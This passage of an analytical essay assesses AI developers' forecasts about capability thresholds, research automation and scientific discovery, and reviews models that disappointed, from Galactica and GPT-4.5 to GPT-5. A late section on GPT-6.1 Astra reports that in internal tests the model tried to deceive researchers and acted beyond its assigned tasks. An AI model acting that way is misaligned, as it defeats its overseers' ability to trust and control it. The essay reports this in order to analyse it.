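| October | OpenAI | An automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI declared the goal met on 6 September | OpenAI |
| November | OpenAI | Very small discoveries by AI in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | OpenAI's agents produced a computer-checked proof for a Millennium problem in September 2026 | Proof-checking software |
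| December | OpenAI | Any new model could reach the "High" level in cybersecurity | OpenAI treated one as having done so in February 2026 | OpenAI |

In five of the seven cases the developer judged its own forecast.

### Warnings about biology

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to sort models by how dangerous their abilities are. In biology, a model is "Medium" if it can help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat and "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create one.

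In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a tool that investigates questions on the web, and rated it Medium. The *Deep research system card* states that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of High and that the company expected them to cross the threshold "in the near future", but it gives no date or probability. In April, OpenAI judged that its next models, o3 and o4-mini, were still below the threshold. Dataconomy reports that on 18 June Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, wrote that the company expected "upcoming models" to reach High. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes the company as saying that safeguards for such models would need "near perfection".

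A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, and treated it as High. The company admits in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. It reasoned that each recent model had improved only a little, but that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold without any single one looking decisive.

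The test results were ambiguous. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. All of the models, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. The agent did better than OpenAI's other models on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but worse than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. It answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5.

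OpenAI also had seven outside experts use the model for three to five hours each. They thought it could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills. They also thought some of the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High that August in nearly the same words. It did so again in 2026 with GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life sciences research. Once a company has applied the safeguards to one model, it has less reason to establish whether the next one needs them, so the original question can stay open for a long time.

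Anthropic had made a similar forecast two months before OpenAI. In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards. This forecast was better than OpenAI's because it specified which model. Anthropic released that model, Claude Opus 4, with the safeguards in May because it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold that requires them. In a small trial, people writing plans for acquiring biological weapons had scored 63% with Opus 4's help and 25% with only the internet.

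### A trial in a real laboratory

These tests measured written answers and plans, but a novice who wants to make a weapon also has to work in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested novices' laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In the summer of 2025, they asked 153 novices to attempt a core set of biology tasks that resemble the work of producing a virus. A randomly chosen half could use language models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet.

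Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, but the difference was not significant. The group with models did better on most individual tasks, especially growing cells (69% against 55%), but none of these differences was significant either.

A trial of this size can reliably detect only a large effect. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, the trial would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if models raised the rate to about 22%. It would miss a doubling of the rate about 70% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not greatly improve what novices could do in a laboratory, but only weak evidence that they gave no help.

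The seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent had come closer to this result than the question-and-answer tests had. A model that knows more than most virologists about why an experiment failed may still be unable to give a beginner the manual skill to do the work or the judgment to notice wrong advice. Anthropic's trial had the same limitation as the question-and-answer tests, because a good written plan may be useless to someone who can't carry it out.

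### Whether a precaution can be a wrong forecast

OpenAI and Anthropic could have been right to apply safeguards to their models in 2025, even if those models turn out not to have needed them.

Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, D the damage that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and c the cost of the safeguards. They are worth applying whenever

p × D > c.

If the damage would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, applying them is worthwhile whenever the chance that they are needed is above 2%. A company that put that chance at 20% should therefore apply them, even though they would prove unnecessary four times out of five. A single trial that finds they were unnecessary cannot show that the decision was mistaken.

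A long series of decisions could be used to check a company's judgment. Suppose a company gave each of 20 models a 20% chance of having the ability, and none of them had it. If the estimates were right, the chance of that result would be only about 1%. This calculation treats the models as independent, which successive versions of the same system are not. Neither company has published a probability, so nobody can check its judgment in this way.

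OpenAI's February statement, by contrast, was a forecast that could prove wrong, because the company said it expected its models to cross the threshold soon. The trial suggests that the forecast was too early, at least for the models of mid-2025. OpenAI's July decision did not confirm it, because by then the company was asking whether it could safely rule out that a model could help novices, not whether a model actually could.

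NTI's *Risky Business*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, nevertheless called the decision a significant step. It also noted that a successful attempt to make a weapon would probably require repeated questions over weeks or months. This would give a company that monitors its users some time to notice.

### Higher thresholds

OpenAI's warnings about cybersecurity followed the same pattern but escalated faster. Deep research was the first model it rated Medium in this area. In December 2025, after scores on its hacking contests had almost tripled in three months, the company said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. That level means roughly that a model could build working attacks on well-defended systems or give real help with complex intrusions. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High, again as a precaution.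 By August it had preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the top level.

A year passed between the first Medium and the first High, and only six months between the first High and a possible Critical. The December warning that a model could reach High was well timed, since one did within two months. But the warning was almost impossible to falsify, because it would also have been consistent with no model reaching High.

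The Astra case also gives some idea of the cost c. OpenAI allowed researchers to run the model only in more secure environments, and the computing power used for models of that class fell by 59% in the following week, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Work on other models used about 85% of the freed computing power. The restriction slowed work on one model but wasted little computing power, so the company could reasonably act on fairly weak evidence.

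Anthropic has a second, higher threshold for help with new chemical or biological weapons rather than known ones. In November 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached that threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

That doubt seems justified. OpenAI's argument about ChatGPT agent applies when abilities cross a threshold gradually, which a cautious company can handle by acting early. If abilities jump, the company has no near misses to react to. Anthropic had no adequate measure of exploitation ready when Mythos Preview's hacking ability jumped, and abilities in biology are harder to measure because the most informative tests take months. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026, after developers had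 released several newer models.

### An automated research intern

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might "totally fail" to meet these goals. Unlike the biology warning, the goals had dates, and OpenAI controlled much of the outcome.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At a conference later that month Altman told developers that "we now have an AI research intern", and a colleague said models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks without help (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

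Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had reached the goal "according to its own metrics". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected more sharply that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself.

Much of OpenAI's evidence was about how heavily researchers used agents. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at public prices, and agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. These figures show that researchers found agents worth running, but they don't measure how good the results were. A few other findings were more informative. Attendance fell at regular sessions that several teams held to help colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But agents did very little high-level planning,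 and people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI published a more detailed follow-up on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents succeeded with no human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
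| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Part of the rise since March may also come from researchers learning which tasks to give agents, rather than from better models.

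OpenAI's definition included tasks lasting a few days, but the success rates OpenAI highlighted were for tasks of up to eight hours. In October, doubling the length of a task cut the success rate by about a quarter, from 46% to 35%. If each further doubling had the same effect, agents would finish about 20% of tasks that take a person two to four working days. That would meet the definition, which requires only that the system can do some such tasks and allows human direction, though an employer would expect more from a human intern.

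Researchers' opinions were also mixed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they complained of agents' poor research judgment and of "AI slop". But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months to keep the best agents. Researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

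On a fair but generous reading, OpenAI therefore met the goal on time, though no outsider has assessed whether it did. The closest thing to an independent check concerns a rival's models. METR, which tested GPT-4 under its earlier name, ARC Evals, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. This was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR post, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

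### Chief executives' dates

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. That October he said this was already true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with.

Better evidence came a year later, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to the filing, Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The filing deserves more weight than a remark on stage because a company can face legal action for false statements in it. However, it does not show when the share first passed 90%, and it covers only one company, which has strong reasons to use its own product. Amodei's forecast came true for Anthropic's code, either on time or up to a year late. If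 he meant code in general, as most listeners assumed, he was wrong about 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the forecast as missed.

Even if the 90% figure for code were correct, it would not mean that AI did 90% of the work. Writing code is only one part of an engineer's job, which also includes deciding what to build and checking the result. Anthropic estimates, partly from Claude's own ratings, that Claude led only 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026.

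Altman's January 2025 forecast was vaguer. He wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed too, though a forecast that something might happen cannot strictly be missed. Developers did sell agents in 2025, and programmers used them heavily. The evidence for a change in companies' output looks much weaker. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was 37%, no higher than before.

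OpenAI underestimated how soon AI would make significant scientific discoveries. In its safety rules of April 2025, the company wrote, "We are on the cusp of systems that can do new science" (Buntz, 2025, *OpenAI framework*). That November, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In September and October 2026, its own models produced a proof for a Millennium problem and results on hundreds of other open questions, so its forecast for significant discoveries was at least a year too late.

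Pachocki's forecast was more accurate. According to The Decoder, around the release of GPT-5.5 in 2026 he called recent progress surprisingly slow and promised big leaps ahead. Those leaps came within months. He had presumably seen early results that outsiders had not, which makes his forecast more informative but less impressive as a prediction.

### Todd's ranking of forecasters

In an October 2026 comparison of forecasts like these with those of other groups, Benjamin Todd concludes that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

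Many of his figures come from a forecasting panel that asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. The table shows some of them.

| Question | Typical forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, at the end of 2026 | Well below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
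| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, at the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasters underestimated how quickly models' abilities would improve, but their errors were much smaller for the economy than for test scores. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

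One weakness of Todd's ranking is that he scored several questions before their deadlines, which mostly exposes forecasts that were too low. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. For example, Todd suspects that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies will prove too optimistic, but it could still come true.

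The comparison is also uneven because the panel's members gave numerical answers to fixed questions, whereas company leaders chose what to predict and how to word it. Anyone scoring the leaders' predictions has to decide which remarks count and what they meant. AI Forecast Ledger collects the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one was correct, that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. But it has the opposite bias to Todd's, because predictions with short deadlines are settled first and tend to be the boldest. The five also include old predictions by people who do not run AI companies.

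Todd's errors are closer to one large mistake than to several separate ones, because benchmark scores, task lengths and revenue all rose with the same acceleration after 2024. Anyone who misjudged that trend would get nearly all of the forecasts wrong.

Todd is open about his own errors, and the main result probably holds despite these objections. If something forecast to take six months takes 18, the forecast is off by a factor of three, which is more than "slightly" suggests. But the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 overestimated the time to a famous mathematical result by a factor of about 17. The leaders' advantage may have little to do with better judgment, since they could see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones. The leaders were not always too optimistic, as OpenAI's forecast about discoveries shows.

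A different objection is that the benchmarks overstate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's task lengths with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the extrapolations give a task length at 80% success that is 33 times what OpenAI's researchers see in their own work and 41 times what Google's see. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes or less.

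Part of this gap may come from the tasks. Researchers sometimes make vague or impossible requests, and METR's tests leave those out. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which few people could do. Naam discusses this objection and still thinks the gap is real and growing. Todd has shown that most forecasters underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. If Naam is right, the company leaders who made forecasts about work, as Altman did in January 2025, were forecasting something harder.

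## Models and products that fell short

Todd found that company leaders tend to expect results a little too soon, so some of their models must have disappointed them. These cases are harder to document than the successes, because a company can delay a disappointing model, give it a name that suggests a smaller advance, or never mention it. Some models were less capable than their developers had hoped, and others cost too much to run or made too many mistakes. Some did roughly what their developers expected but annoyed the public.

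### Galactica's three days

On 15 November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model it had trained on 48 million scientific articles. Meta said the model could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge" (Snoswell and Burgess 2022, *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that anyone could type in some text and get a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything" (MIT Technology Review, quoted in Hasnain 2022).

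Users soon got Meta's academic paper generator to write convincing articles about nonsense. Silicon Republic reports that testers found biased text that looked real but was essentially pseudo-science. The researchers took the demo offline on the third day. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces their statement, in which they offered the models to researchers who wanted to study them.

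Galactica was less reliable than Meta had advertised, but Meta seems to have known roughly what the model could do. In Meta's own tests, it recalled 68% of a set of scientific equations, compared with 49% for GPT-3, and Meta warned on the demonstration page that language models make things up. Meta misjudged how badly people would react to such mistakes in a tool it had advertised for writing scientific papers. ChatGPT, released 13 days after Meta withdrew the Galactica demonstration, also invented facts and references, but OpenAI presented it as a chatbot and listed the problem in its launch post.

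### From Orion to GPT-4.5

Around early 2023, OpenAI set out to make a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on a recorded discussion among the team. "Smarter" has no unit, but OpenAI's version numbers track scale. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the same discussion, explains that each whole number stands for a hundredfold increase in scale, so half a number stands for a tenfold increase.

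OpenAI had meant GPT-4.5, which it called Orion, to be GPT-5, according to two former employees interviewed for *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025). The Information reported that Altman told staff in May 2024 he expected the model to be significantly better than the last flagship model.

*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that Orion matched GPT-4 after only a quarter of its training, but the finished model's lead over GPT-4 was much smaller than GPT-4's lead over GPT-3. The early result was less promising than it looked, because the rest of the training could only increase the total computation fourfold. On a scaling law where every tenfold increase reduces the loss by 11%, that would reduce it by about 7%.

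People familiar with OpenAI's Orion project told Bloomberg, in a report that NDTV republished, that the model did not reach the desired performance and did poorly on programming questions it had not been trained on. *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024) reported that OpenAI had done several training runs at about half a billion dollars each, and that the project had missed an expected date of mid-2024.

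OpenAI released the model on 27 February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". The table shows some scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025).

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
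| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, especially at recalling facts. But o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, easily beat it at mathematics and on the software problems. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the type of question, whereas testers had preferred GPT-4's answers to its predecessor's 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 also cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. OpenAI doubted from the start whether it would keep selling programmers access to the model, and stopped that July. In the first version of the system card, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", but it deleted the line within hours, according to Kahn.

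OpenAI's researchers denied that scaling had failed. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Chen said the company had projected GPT-4.5's performance from all its earlier models and was "seeing the same returns". He said the name 4.5 matched the projection, and that OpenAI had also stopped and restarted training for GPT-4 and its reasoning models.

Chen's account and the leaks can both be true. Chen compared the model with a projection from scaling laws, while the people who spoke to reporters compared it with hopes for a GPT-5. But Chen was speaking on launch day, when he had strong reason to defend the product, and OpenAI has not published the projection, although it did publish one for GPT-4.

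The team had probably lowered its hopes by the launch. A speaker in the recorded discussion said that people liked GPT-4.5 "much more than we thought". The model therefore fell short of the original plan but exceeded what the team expected at release.

### Why a well-predicted loss can disappoint

Under a scaling law, each further gain costs far more than the last. Amodei gives an invented example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important programming tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each step adds 20 percentage points, but the first costs an extra $9 million and the second an extra $90 million. A company could predict both gains correctly and still find that the second was poor value.

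OpenAI's loss figures imply that the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 40% with GPT-4, but only to 42% with GPT-4.5. Users notice when a task that used to fail starts to work, and such a small improvement may make that happen for few tasks. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an OpenAI researcher describes the opposite experience in 2026, when progress suddenly seemed fast once reliability passed the level at which AI tools begin to feel useful.

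Training data had also begun to run short. In 2022 DeepMind's researchers fitted a scaling law, known as Chinchilla after one of their models, that treats size and data separately:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and E is the irreducible loss. DeepMind's values for A and B were about 406 and 411. For a model with a trillion parameters and 13 trillion tokens of text, the last two terms are 0.034 and 0.087. If the developer uses ten times as much computation and increases model size and data by the same factor, their sum falls by 29%. If it has no more text and only enlarges the model, the sum falls by 15%, and an infinitely large model would reduce it by only 28%.

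A member of the GPT-4.5 team said that OpenAI was limited mainly by computing power up to GPT-4, but became "much more data bound" in some areas with GPT-4.5. The company hired people to write new code and solve mathematics problems for Orion to learn from. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* quotes a Wall Street Journal passage saying that 1,000 people each writing 5,000 words a day would take months to produce a billion tokens. At that rate, they would need about 5,000 years to produce the estimated 13 trillion tokens used to train GPT-4.

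Large runs also break down in ways that small ones do not. If a processor fails once every five years on average, a group of a thousand has a failure about every two days, and a group of 100,000 has one every 26 minutes. OpenAI could not fit the GPT-4.5 run into a single cluster of processors, so it had to link several, and the new hardware failed especially often at first. One bug crashed the run about once every hundred or thousand steps and looked like several unrelated problems. When the team voted on the likely cause, the fewest votes went to the correct answer, an error in how PyTorch, a widely used free program for training neural networks, added up numbers. A forecast from small runs is only good if the large run works as well as they did, which the curve fitted to the small runs cannot show.

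### Claude 3.5 Opus

In June 2024 Anthropic promised to release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest of three new models, later that year, as Willison noted at the time. Willison (2024) found in the Wayback Machine that Anthropic's website still listed the model on 8 October but not on 22 October. Anthropic told Bloomberg that removing it was a marketing decision. In November Amodei said the company still planned to release the model but gave no date (The Decoder, *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*).

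A person familiar with the project told Bloomberg that the finished model did better than its predecessor in tests, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost. But Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) write in *Scaling Laws* that the model improved as expected, and that Anthropic kept it for internal use, to write training data and judge answers for a new version of the much cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

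Amodei wrote the following January that no larger or costlier model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet, which he said was trained 9 to 12 months earlier. Those dates fit the original version of June 2024 better than the improved version of October, which Patel and colleagues were describing, so his statement may not refute theirs. Either way, Claude 3.5 Opus apparently wasn't good enough to justify its running cost. It is still unclear whether it also fell short of Anthropic's forecast for its abilities. Anthropic released its next Opus model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

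### Behemoth and Siri

Meta and Apple both announced systems before they were good enough to release. In April 2025 Meta said that Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with almost two trillion parameters, already beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests while still in training. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve the model and that some staff doubted it was enough of an advance to release. Meta had postponed it from April to June, and then to autumn or later. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor results in internal tests.

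Behemoth fell short in ability, at least by the standards of that summer. A large model takes months to train, and its competitors improve in the meantime. Behemoth was not a reasoning model, and by then several companies were selling good reasoning models.

Apple's shortfall was mainly in reliability. In June 2024 it demonstrated a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, that could draw on a person's messages and calendar and carry out tasks in several apps. It advertised these features with that autumn's iPhone, but in March 2025 it postponed them and said they were taking longer than it had thought. Bloomberg reported that the features worked properly only between two thirds and 80% of the time in tests.

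Small errors add up over several steps, as they did in GPT-3's sums. If finding a message, working out the time of a flight and adding it to a calendar each succeed 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 73% of the time. That is good enough for a demonstration, where the presenter chooses the request, but not for a phone that people rely on every day. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support a future version of Siri.

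### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Altman compared GPT-4 to a university student and GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Many users were disappointed. GPT-5 was supposed to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model for each question, but this mechanism failed on the first day, so people often got worse answers than the system could give. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but restored it for paying customers after people who preferred its manner protested.

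GPT-5 did better in tests than its reception suggested. METR estimated that it could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours, compared with an hour and a half for o3, released in April. The improvement over GPT-4 was much larger, but users had already seen most of it in the models released in between. Programmers' opinions changed repeatedly over the next few weeks, and Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* describes how OpenAI's tools became more popular. GPT-5 therefore fell short mostly in how people received it, and OpenAI caused much of that through its publicity and a clumsy launch.

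GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether larger training runs still produced better models. Epoch AI estimates that it used less training computation than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had focused on post-training, which gave better returns, and could not yet scale post-training up to the size of the GPT-4.5 run.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. The company had planned to release the model in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. OpenAI expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help, but in internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't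 Quite Meet the Bar'*.

GPT-6.1 Astra may have been able to do what users asked, but OpenAI could not trust it to stay within its instructions. Greater ability can make this fault more serious, because a more capable model can take on longer tasks and may deceive people more convincingly. If a model oversteps its instructions once in a thousand steps, it will do so at least once in about 10% of tasks with 100 steps and 63% of tasks with 1,000.

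OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 because it feared misuse, but it found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra in its own tests. OpenAI had planned to release the model within weeks, so the product presumably fell short of its expectations. This is weak evidence about whether the model's abilities met the forecast. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Whether 2024 was a ceiling

Bloomberg's November 2024 report described trouble at three leading companies. In addition to the problems with Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus, it cited three people who said the next version of Google's Gemini was not meeting internal expectations, though Google said it was pleased with its progress. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Bloomberg that the bubble around human-level AI was "bursting a little bit". Sparks (2024) wrote in *Growing Signs of AI Development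 Slowdown* that the era of explosive growth might be ending. A few months later, Marcus pointed out that OpenAI still had not released GPT-5, despite having enormous resources and every reason to build it.

The sceptics had a point, because some enthusiasts had promised that scale alone would be enough. In 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" (Fortune, 2025). But OpenAI's Orion model disappointed people inside the company, and making it larger without enough new data had come to yield too little improvement for the money.

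But the sceptics had mistaken temporary difficulties with pretraining for a limit on the whole field. OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, a month after Bloomberg's report, and reasoning training soon brought larger gains than Orion had. Pretraining recovered too, and the loss of OpenAI's base models fell much faster after February 2026.

Some people made better forecasts in the same weeks. Amodei called scaling laws only "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain. Patel and colleagues argued that companies would find further gains in reasoning and in training data written by models. They also reported that Anthropic saw a way to reach 80% on FrontierMath in the medium term, at a time when the best score was 2%. Less than two years later, the best score was 94%. The report about Anthropic is second-hand and gives no exact date, but it suggests that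 Anthropic was expecting rapid progress while outsiders were discussing a slowdown.

### Failures that stay private

The public knows about the trouble with Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus mainly because people inside the companies talked to reporters. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies sometimes train larger models that are "not yet ready" or that need more than one attempt, but he did not say how many. Companies mostly release what works, so any count based on released models will include too few that did worse than their developers expected.

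Uneven reporting could have a large effect on the public record. If developers had 20 upward surprises and 20 downward ones, but the public heard about 18 of the upward ones and six of the downward ones, upward surprises would appear three times as common. A three-to-one ratio in the public record could therefore arise even if developers had no tendency to underestimate their models.

However, a model that goes unreleased did not necessarily fall short of its developer's expectations. Many training runs are experiments that nobody was confident about. If Patel and colleagues are right, Claude 3.5 Opus performed as well as Anthropic had predicted, and Anthropic kept it private because of its cost. Companies also keep models that exceed their expectations private for a while, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview while testing the model's hacking ability.

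The largest failures are probably the hardest to hide. Hundreds of people worked on GPT-4.5, and reporters learned of its difficulties months before its release. Smaller models and abandoned products involve fewer people, so their failures are more likely to go unreported. These missing cases matter for judging how accurate developers' forecasts are on average, but much less for judging how dangerous the most capable model might be, because one company's failure does not make another company's model weaker.
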